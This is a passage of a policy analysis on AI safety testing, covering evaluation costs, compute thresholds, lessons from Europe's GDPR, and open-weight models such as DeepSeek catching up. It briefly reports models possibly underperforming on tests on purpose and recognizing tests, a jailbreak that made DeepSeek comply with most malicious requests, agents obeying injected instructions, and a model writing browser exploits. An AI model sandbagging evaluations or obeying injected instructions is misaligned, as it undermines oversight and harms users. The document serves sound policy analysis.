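In cyber tests, short tasks can show that a model has the separate skills for an attack without showing that it can carry one out. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks but completed the full attack in The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security evaluation company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. On a harder suite with real software and hardware, it solved 39 percent of the "hard" challenges and none of the "elite" ones.

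A cheap test is most dangerous when it makes a model look weaker than it is, because then nobody tests it further. This can happen if the testers put little effort into eliciting the model's abilities, if the model does badly on purpose, or if the danger lies in something the questions don't cover.

More money does not remove this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes dozens of pages to whether its models might act against the company's intentions, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. It acknowledges that the models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the report's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models'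 abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had far more access for its next assessment, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

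These reviews examined whether a model might misbehave on its own or speed up AI research, which is harder to test than whether it can break into a server. Still, if skilled evaluators with privileged access to one of the richest AI companies end up with a best guess, a startup that pays $100,000 for an evaluation should not expect it to prove that a model is safe. A law can't sensibly require such proof, though it can require an honest effort to find dangerous abilities.

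### Are there enough evaluators?

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes the field as a small number of specialized private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI says it studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years, or about 15 a year. It also does other research, so it could presumably test more if testing were its only job, but probably not hundreds.

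The deepest assessments take the most people. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR has placed six evaluators at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to understand how evaluations can go wrong and should have no financial stake in the company. Few people meet the first condition, and some of those who do fail the second. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better.

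METR also says a shortage of talent, more than cost, is the main obstacle to more laboratory trials. If a law suddenly required thousands of evaluations, that shortage could let evaluators charge more, and the largest developers could outbid everyone else, including startups, for their time.

### Three companies

The cost model in the first section needs a price per test, and the estimates here use two. One is for a *screen*, which consists of a question set, ordinary agent tasks and ten runs on a simulated network, with no elicitation. Usage costs about $1,300 at the prices above, and most of a day of a specialist's time brings the total to $2,000.

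A *full evaluation* costs about $10,000 in usage, based on the upper end of the agent prices and twelve runs on a hard network. It also takes 18 weeks of specialist time: eight for elicitation, four for grading, and six for setup, containment and the report. At $5,000 a week, the labor costs $90,000, which brings the total to about $100,000. The usage figures come mostly from published prices, but the weeks and the weekly rate are assumptions. A laboratory trial adds $1.9 million per model if nobody shares it.

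The fixed compliance cost is an assumed $100,000 a year for every company. The number of models per company is also an assumption.

The fine-tuning startup spends an assumed $2 million a year, almost none of it on training, and releases four models. The startup that trains from scratch spends an assumed $10 million and releases two models. Its budget would cover two training runs at $1.5 million each, the top of the range that *Puro-2B* gives for reproducing other developers' small models.

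The leading laboratory releases six models. It does one 10^26 FLOP training run a year, which costs about $250 million. If such runs make up 10 percent of its research compute, the lowest share that Denain and Wu found, it spends $2.5 billion on research compute. Its whole budget is larger, so the table overstates its testing burden.

| Company | Yearly budget | Models a year | Screens only | Full evaluations | Full evaluations and trials |
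|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning startup | $2 million | 4 | 5.4% | 25% | 405% |
| Startup training from scratch | $10 million | 2 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 41% |
| Leading laboratory | $2.5 billion | 6 | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

"Death knell" fairly describes the last column for the fine-tuning startup, and perhaps for the other startup too. A full evaluation without a trial is a serious burden for the fine-tuner but tolerable for the company that trains from scratch. For a company like MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute in a year, four full evaluations and the fixed cost would come to about 0.4 percent of that spending.

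The leading laboratory's evaluations would surely be more demanding than a startup's, but even at $1 million each, its burden would be about 0.24 percent, a hundredth of the fine-tuner's. The premise that testing falls hardest on small firms therefore holds up well, though whether testing is expensive depends on the kind of test.

If a law required only screens, $100,000 of the fine-tuner's $108,000 burden would be fixed cost, so making the test cheaper or free would help little. Simplifying the paperwork would help much more, and so would letting a startup rely on the original developer's evaluation when it changes a model only slightly. With one full evaluation a year instead of four, the fine-tuner's burden would fall from 25 to 10 percent.

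None of these figures includes the cost of waiting. A company that spends $2 million a year spends about $167,000 a month, so a month-long queue before it can sell its product costs it more than the evaluation. A large company with other products on sale can bear the delay more easily.

### The national bill

The cost of testing every model in a country depends mostly on what counts as a model. The definition could cover every public upload, including fine-tuned versions and copies converted to another file format, or only new base models, which are trained from scratch. The estimates below assume a million uploads and 500 base models a year. Both numbers are guesses, and the estimated costs change in proportion to them. Epoch AI's count of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP covers several years but leaves out smaller models, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

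The last option in the table is to screen every model and then fully evaluate those that fail, meaning they score high enough to cause concern. Its figures are based on 1 percent of uploads and 10 percent of base models failing. The rate for uploads is lower because many are presumably copies or very weak models. "Specialists" is the number of people needed full-time.

| Rule | Every upload: cost | Every upload: specialists | Every base model: cost | Every base model: specialists |
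|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of all | $100 billion | 360,000 | $50 million | 180 |
| Screen only | $2 billion | 2,800 | $1 million | 1 or 2 |
| Screen, then full evaluation of those that fail | $3 billion | 6,400 | $6 million | about 20 |

Fully evaluating every upload is not feasible, and a lack of people would prevent it long before a lack of money. Fully evaluating every base model would cost about as much as two training runs of 10^25 FLOP, which a government could easily pay. But it would also need 180 specialists, thirty times as many as METR has placed at Anthropic. Screening the models first would reduce that to about 20 specialists, which seems achievable.

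Screening uploads could also cost much less. Software could recognize exact copies without testing them, and a fully automatic question set costs about $50 per model instead of $2,000, or $50 million for a million uploads. Full evaluations of the 10,000 models that fail would still cost $1 billion, so the government would need a screen that sends fewer models to full evaluation, or a narrower definition.

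For base models, companies' compliance overhead may cost more than the tests. If 250 companies train the 500 models and each pays the fixed cost of $100,000, the overhead totals $25 million, about four times the cost of screening and follow-up tests.

Screening saves money, but it lets some dangerous models through. Suppose that five of the 500 base models are dangerous, that a compute threshold would have missed all five, and that a full evaluation would catch each of them. Fully evaluating all 500 then costs $10 million per dangerous model found. If the screen flags only three of the five, that figure falls to $2 million and the total cost falls by $44 million, but two dangerous models reach the public.

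Shortening the screen makes this worse, especially for predicting a model's score rather than its rank. Ndzomga found that testers can drop 44 to 70 percent of the tasks in an agent benchmark and still rank the agents well. Even in the hardest setting he tried, the best method for choosing tasks put 90 percent of pairs of agents in the right order. The shortened tests were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score, especially when the agent used unfamiliar software. A short screen therefore suits a rule like Cohere's, which selects the top few percent, better than one that selects every model above a fixed danger level.

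His method also keeps the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents solved, and drops those that almost none could. That is sensible for a leaderboard but risky for a safety screen, because a new dangerous ability would probably show up first in the tasks that earlier models all failed. A regulator could keep a few of those tasks in the screen for perhaps a few hundred dollars per model.

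## What Europe's privacy law did to small firms and market shares

According to the startup argument, a costly safety rule would drive small AI firms out of business and leave more of the market to the largest ones. Europe already has a similar rule for privacy, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union passed in April 2016 and began enforcing on May 25, 2018. It covers nearly anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU, from a bank in Frankfurt to a one-person app developer in Toronto with European users.

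*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson 2023) reviews what economists have learned about Europe's privacy law. Firms need a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data. They must also encrypt the data, audit how they use it, and report a breach within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. A company with €5 million in revenue could in theory be fined four times its revenue, although most fines made public by September 2022 were €10,000 or less.

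### How a privacy law can favor large firms

The most familiar way the law burdens small firms more than large ones is through fixed compliance costs. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* cites a typical compliance cost, based on survey figures, of $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones. The large firm pays about 41 times as much, but it may have 200 times the revenue. If the smaller firm had revenue of $50 million and the larger one $10 billion, compliance would cost 3.4 percent of the smaller firm's revenue and 0.7 percent of the larger one's.

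Customers can also favor established suppliers. A website that shares visitors' data with an advertising company takes on some legal risk from what that company does. If the website uses fewer suppliers, it may keep the largest because their products are better or because it trusts them to follow the law. A small supplier could then lose business even if it complied perfectly and at no cost.

Legal uncertainty is the third mechanism. The GDPR has 99 articles, and national regulators differ in how strictly they apply them. Investors know that a startup, unlike a large company, may be unable to pay for legal advice or survive a mistake.

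Subsidies would help with the fixed cost, but they would do little to reassure cautious customers or clarify the law.

### Websites and their suppliers

The best evidence on market shares comes from Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy & market concentration* (2022). Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which outside companies each site's pages contacted. These companies provide services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics.

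Before enforcement, a site used 14.5 of these suppliers on average. One week after enforcement began, it used about two fewer, a drop of roughly 15 percent. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The index rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25 percent, from 348 to 436.

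Google and Facebook account for the increase in concentration. Among all other companies, concentration fell by 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. The increase was similar on sites with and without a tool for requesting consent, which suggests that it came from the websites' choices and not from visitors refusing to share data with unfamiliar companies.

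Even the higher figures are far below 2,500, the level at which American regulators then called a market highly concentrated. But the index can make this industry look more competitive than it is, because one site often uses several advertising companies at once. The index is also based on how many sites use each supplier, not how much they pay.

Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018. The number of suppliers and the overall index had returned to about their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. One possible reason is weak enforcement, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson reports that websites cut suppliers again when the French regulator set them a new deadline in April 2021, and the market again became more concentrated. If weak enforcement is the reason the effect faded, a rule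 that regulators enforced consistently might have a longer-lasting effect.

The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) measures concentration among companies that track users inside mobile apps. On the same 10,000-point scale, concentration rose from 1,120 in 2017 to 1,150 in 2020, but it fell slightly, from 710 to 670, when popular apps counted for more.

### The apps that disappeared

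*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave Google's Play Store and reduced the entry of new ones by 47 percent. The study followed 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when enforcement began.

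The apps that left made up only about 3 percent of usage, so most users would hardly have noticed. The loss of new apps matters more, because the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers apparently could not tell beforehand which apps would succeed, so when fewer of them released apps, users missed out on popular apps as well as obscure ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the value consumers get from apps would eventually fall by about a third.

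Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute that the law caused the exits. Google began removing outdated apps at about the same time, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before enforcement began. Apple's store, where the GDPR also applied, had no comparable drop. It went from 2.03 million apps to 1.96 million over the summer of 2018.

A comparison between countries doesn't show whether the privacy law or a purge by Google caused apps to leave Google's store. In the year after enforcement began, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same result. They also found that apps asking for sensitive permissions were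 about twice as likely to leave within a quarter. That fits their explanation, but Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules.

The drop in new apps is harder to attribute to causes other than the law, because entry also fell by half on Apple's store, where Google's purge had no effect. But the drop began before the law was enforced, perhaps because developers anticipated it or because a market with millions of apps was becoming saturated.

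The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers, also by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer removed several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear. The survey could not reach developers who had already gone out of business, so it may understate the damage. It is good evidence that the GDPR discouraged some small products, but not that large companies took over their users.

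### Investment and profits

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, the number of monthly deals for European ventures fell 26 percent relative to American ones after enforcement began. The decline was about 30 percent for companies up to three years old and 31 percent for those that relied more on data. It was largest in the first six months, but part of it continued for at least six more.

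These are relative declines. If an investor moved $1 million from a Berlin startup to one in Boston, Europe would lose a deal and America would gain one, so the comparison would exaggerate Europe's loss. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results, so a boom in America is less likely to explain them. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that, in industries more exposed to the law, European deals with American investors but no European ones had a 19 percent relative decline. It also found that American investors were less willing to lead a deal. Foreign investors have more trouble judging how a local regulator will behave, so legal uncertainty is a plausible cause.

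Effects on existing companies were smaller. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied about 277,000 patent-holding companies outside the EU. Technology companies more exposed to European consumers had 2.1 percent lower profits after enforcement began, but their sales did not change. The drop in profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019 on. One-off expenses rose but ordinary operating expenses did not, which is consistent with companies mostly paying once to rebuild their systems. An earlier version of the study, which Citi summarized, put the drop in profits at 8 percent, so these estimates depend a lot on the data and method.

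Frey and Presidente found that small firms suffered more than large ones when they measured size by employees or assets, but not when they measured it by sales. They advise caution because their data contain too few small firms. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, compared European companies with American ones and also found that small and medium-sized firms that rely on data did worst.

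There is therefore fairly good evidence that small firms bore more of the cost, but little evidence that large firms made lasting gains in market share, and most of that comes from online advertising.

### What happens when a law exempts small firms

Exempting small firms is an obvious remedy, but it gives them a reason to stay small. Many French labor laws apply only to companies with at least 50 employees, which must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other things. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that far more French companies had 49 employees than 50 between 1995 and 2007.

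The estimated cost of the duties to a company was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could have fallen freely. Productive companies stayed too small, and too many people worked for less productive ones. Small companies gained because they escaped the duties and paid lower wages than they otherwise would have.

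Most of the French cost grows with each additional worker, so it makes companies smaller even when they are far above the threshold. In Garicano and colleagues' model, a fixed cost causes companies to bunch just below the threshold but gives a much larger company no reason to shrink.

Testing an AI model is closer to a fixed cost. A full evaluation costs roughly the same for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP as for one trained with 5 × 10^26, so a compute threshold should mainly affect developers who would otherwise end up slightly above it. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could stop at 0.99 × 10^26 and lose very little performance. The economic damage would be small, but the public would get an untested model about as capable as a tested one.

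A low threshold would distort developers' choices more than a high one. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $250,000, while a full evaluation and a year's fixed compliance cost come to $200,000. Crossing a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would nearly double a developer's bill, so many developers would have good reason to stay below it. At 10^26 FLOP, the same $200,000 would add less than 0.1% to the cost of the run.

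### From privacy to AI

The GDPR was a modest expense for most companies. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues estimate in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that it raised the cost of data by 22 percent but total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Full evaluations of every model would use about a quarter of the example fine-tuning startup's budget. If the GDPR's much lighter burden discouraged new apps and investment, universal evaluation could do far more harm. Screening alone would impose a burden closer to the GDPR's, though still heavier for such a startup.

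The GDPR was harsher than a testing requirement in another respect, because it limited what companies could do with data they had been selling or using for advertising. Of the surveyed German developers who relied on advertising, 38 percent reported lower revenue. Testing an AI model takes time and money but doesn't restrict the business of a company whose model passes.

Testing rules may also make customers less wary of startups than the GDPR did. A website could be penalized under the GDPR for a supplier's behavior, whereas most proposals for testing AI put the duty on the developer, so a customer has less to fear from choosing a startup. A good result on a respected test might even help a startup by reassuring customers who had never heard of it. If the results are hard to interpret, as they often are, customers might still prefer a well-known developer.

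A compute threshold creates less legal uncertainty than universal evaluation. A startup that plans to spend $1 million on training can tell its investors on the first day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP won't apply to it. Under universal evaluation, nobody knows whether the model will pass until the company has spent the money.

Other barriers to entry also affect whether testing keeps competitors out. The table compares the estimated $100,000 cost of a full evaluation with the cost of training.

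| Model | Training cost | Full evaluation as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for 49 hours on one chip | under $200 | more than 50,000% |
| Puro-2B, trained on consumer graphics cards | about $5,000 | about 2,000% |
| Small model trained from scratch on rented chips | $1.5 million | 7% |
| Run of 10^25 FLOP | $25 million | 0.4% |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP | $250 million | 0.04% |

Training the largest models is already too expensive for nearly every company. With a $1.9 million laboratory trial added, testing would cost 0.8 percent as much as a 10^26-operation training run. A company that can raise $250 million can raise another $2 million, so dropping the tests would add few competitors among developers of these models.

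For small models, testing can cost far more than training. Requiring tests for every model could still benefit the largest laboratories. A startup's fine-tuned model for accountants, for example, competes with general-purpose models for the same customers. If the requirement put that startup out of business, some of its customers would go directly to a large laboratory. Others would choose a product built on a large laboratory's model, which would also earn the laboratory money.

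### Do large laboratories want regulation?

Because of this possibility, some critics suspect the motives of AI companies that support safety laws. A large company might gladly accept a rule that costs it $1 million if the same rule costs each small rival a tenth of its budget. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it when he was President Trump's AI adviser.

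The GDPR gives the suspicion some support. Frey and Presidente note that Facebook hired about 1,000 people in response to the law and doubled its EU lobbying budget in 2017. When enforcement began, websites favored Facebook and Google over their competitors. But we can't tell from a lobbying budget what a company asked for, and a company can benefit from a law it tried to stop.

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the burden of such a rule falls on the largest developers. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the startups in the earlier examples would pay nothing. A laboratory that wanted to hurt them would do better to campaign for testing every model. The Los Angeles Times described California's SB 1047 as opposed by Silicon Valley, and one would not expect the industry to oppose a bill that benefited it.

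This is a good reply for startups but a weaker one for mid-sized challengers. Suppose two companies each train one model above the threshold, and the duties cost each of them $5 million a year. That would equal 0.2 percent of research compute spending for a leader that spends $2.5 billion, and 1 percent for a challenger that spends $500 million. The leader might also have helped write the testing standards, and so might already do most of what they require.

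A burden of 1 percent probably wouldn't stop a serious challenger, though a long wait for approval might. A company can also sincerely believe in a safety rule and profit from it. Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motive, but they can check who its proposal would cover. A large laboratory that asked the government to require full evaluations of every small model would deserve much more suspicion than one that supported duties only for companies like itself.

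## DeepSeek and the models a compute line misses

A compute threshold spares startups without putting the public at risk only if the models below it are harmless. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model that performed about as well as the leading American models of the time. Training it took far less compute than the EU or American thresholds.

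### How much compute DeepSeek-V3 took

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the US threshold of 10^26. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold, but most of those operations never took place. The reported chip time also supports the lower figure, because it implies about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, a believable speed for a close relative of the H100.

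DeepSeek reports that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs. V3 would have been far below both the compute and cost thresholds in California's SB 1047.

V3 therefore showed that a model below the compute line can be capable, but it did not establish whether such a model can be dangerous. DeepSeek compared V3 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and even the later models in the 2025 laboratory trial gave beginners no significant help.

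### What American testers found

CAISI is the US government's AI testing center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models, including the reasoning model R1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model.

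DeepSeek's safeguards were much worse. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

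The announcement was partly political, with the Commerce Secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", but both sides of the threshold debate can use its measurements. The lag in cyber tasks supports the idea that low-compute models are less dangerous. The jailbreak result counts against it, because a slightly weaker model that answers nearly everything may help a criminal more than a stronger one that refuses. Refusals matter less for open-weight models, though, because users can often remove them by fine-tuning.

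### How a model gets ahead of its compute

**Better methods and data.** For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's published training recipe and public data from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better recipes the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, a doubling roughly every 13 months. This is slower than the nine-month doubling cited earlier, and the experiments used a millionth of the compute in the EU threshold, so the result may not hold for large models. But anyone, including a startup, can download public data, so such gains spread easily.

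**Distillation and reuse.** DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from an R1-series model into V3 during V3's final stage of training, which took about 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2 percent of the total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing a model like this can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. It also estimates that enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it uses 20 to 76 percent less compute than starting again.

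**Reinforcement learning.** After pretraining a model on text, developers have it attempt tasks and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch AI's capabilities index, as they appear to be, the 22-point difference is almost three times the average 8-point gap Epoch AI found between the best open and closed models in early 2026. A full count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, but the formula used above for V3 covers only pretraining.

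Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer, on longer reasoning or more attempts, can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal computation can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. Users pay for this computation after training has finished, so a count of training compute can't include it.

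An attacker may be willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

Specialized biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. President Biden's 2023 executive order set their threshold at 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the general one, which suggests that its drafters did not think one threshold would work for both. A training run of that size costs about $250,000, which a small biotechnology company could afford. Testing every model would require designing different tests for these ones, because a multiple-choice virology test is useless for a model that only outputs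 DNA.

### The objections of 2024

The researcher Sara Hooker anticipated much of this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected partly because many improvements to a model add little or nothing to its training compute.

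Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional article against thresholds, gave early examples of companies getting more from less compute. He pointed to a Cohere model that came a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with about one eighteenth of the parameters. He also described how the Japanese company Sakana AI merged existing open models into a better one without training anything from scratch.

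Ball expected companies with little compute, including Chinese ones, to match the leaders' earlier results soon, and DeepSeek did so within the year. He also predicted that a threshold left at 10^26 would eventually cover much of the industry, which has not happened so far. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and knew of none above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. At today's prices, each of those 81 would still cost more than $200 million to train.

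Ball also thought regulation was hard to justify when advanced AI had caused so little obvious harm. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because OpenAI's models have since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network.

Pretraining may since have begun to improve faster. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published pretraining loss figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since, by 0.156 a year.

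The implications for thresholds depend on the cause. If OpenAI found better methods, a fixed threshold is losing effectiveness faster than the older estimates imply. If it mainly used more compute, the threshold would still catch the new models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI did some of each. By this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied the research it had accumulated and used its spare compute. That seems enough to explain much of the jump, and one company catching up is weak evidence that everybody now needs much less compute.

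### How far open-weight models trail

Three studies help estimate how soon a freely available model could match a leading model that turned out to be dangerous. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a closed model first reached each open model's score. *How far behind are open models?* uses a similar method on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) tests one model in five fields, using some questions that developers could not have seen.

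| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on cyber tests, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
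| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open models look better on public tests than on private ones. V4 Pro was level with models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but with one released eight months earlier on CAISI's. On CAISI's hacking tasks, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32 percent, against 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A cheap screen built from public benchmarks would therefore tend to overestimate open models. This is safer than underestimating them, though it sends more harmless models to full evaluation.

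A short lag doesn't prove that a model used little compute. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo with 55 billion active parameters, so it would need 30 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 300 trillion to reach 10^26. Moonshot, another Chinese company, built Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. If K3 activates the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3, about 150 billion are active. Pretraining on 15 to 30 trillion tokens would then take 1.4 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning would add to that. This estimate is only a guess, but it puts the best open-weight model above the EU line and below the American one.

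The evidence is better for models well below both lines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year. A model with 30 billion parameters, roughly what such a card can hold, would need to be trained on 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold. So a capability that first appears in a giant model can probably spread within about a year to models that no current threshold covers.

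### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's latest release shows how quickly a dangerous skill can grow without a new base model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model differs from K3 mainly in its later training, with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

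| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want an open model to extend what anyone could already download. This lowered the model's score by about ten percentage points, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The skill seems to come largely from general training in coding, so removing the obviously dangerous data takes away only part of it.

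A regulator that had tested K3 and exempted later versions as minor variations would have missed this. Heim and Koessler suggest that a variation may not need its own evaluation, which works well for a model fine-tuned to write in a company's house style. But if a model has had further reinforcement learning on coding, a regulator would want to run at least a quick hacking test. Ten runs on a simulated network cost less than $1,000 on the earlier estimates.

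### Will a new danger appear first above the line?

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They reply that a threshold has to catch the first model with a dangerous ability, which will probably still be one of the models with the most compute, because better methods help large developers too. The lags in the table support this argument, since closed models from the richest companies reached every measured level first. Moonshot itself says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models at hacking.

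On this view, a threshold works as an alarm. When a large model fails a test, the government has perhaps three to ten months before others can download something similar, and it can use that time to fix vulnerable software or start testing smaller models. That is little time to pass a new law. SB 1047 took about seven months to pass California's legislature, and the governor then vetoed it. An alarm is much more useful if the law already lets a regulator extend testing to smaller models.

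The argument that dangerous capabilities will appear first in larger models is weakest for specialized models. The first dangerous model of DNA sequences may come from a biology laboratory that has never trained a large language model, in which case no larger model would have provided a warning. Intensive reinforcement learning in one narrow skill might also make a smaller model dangerous first, though in hacking the leaders have stayed ahead.

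The evidence here suggests that models below 10^25 FLOP acquire dangerous abilities after the largest models do, and a fixed threshold will miss the models that catch up this way. It does not establish that a model below 10^25 FLOP has ever been the first to reach a dangerous ability.

### Counting more of the compute

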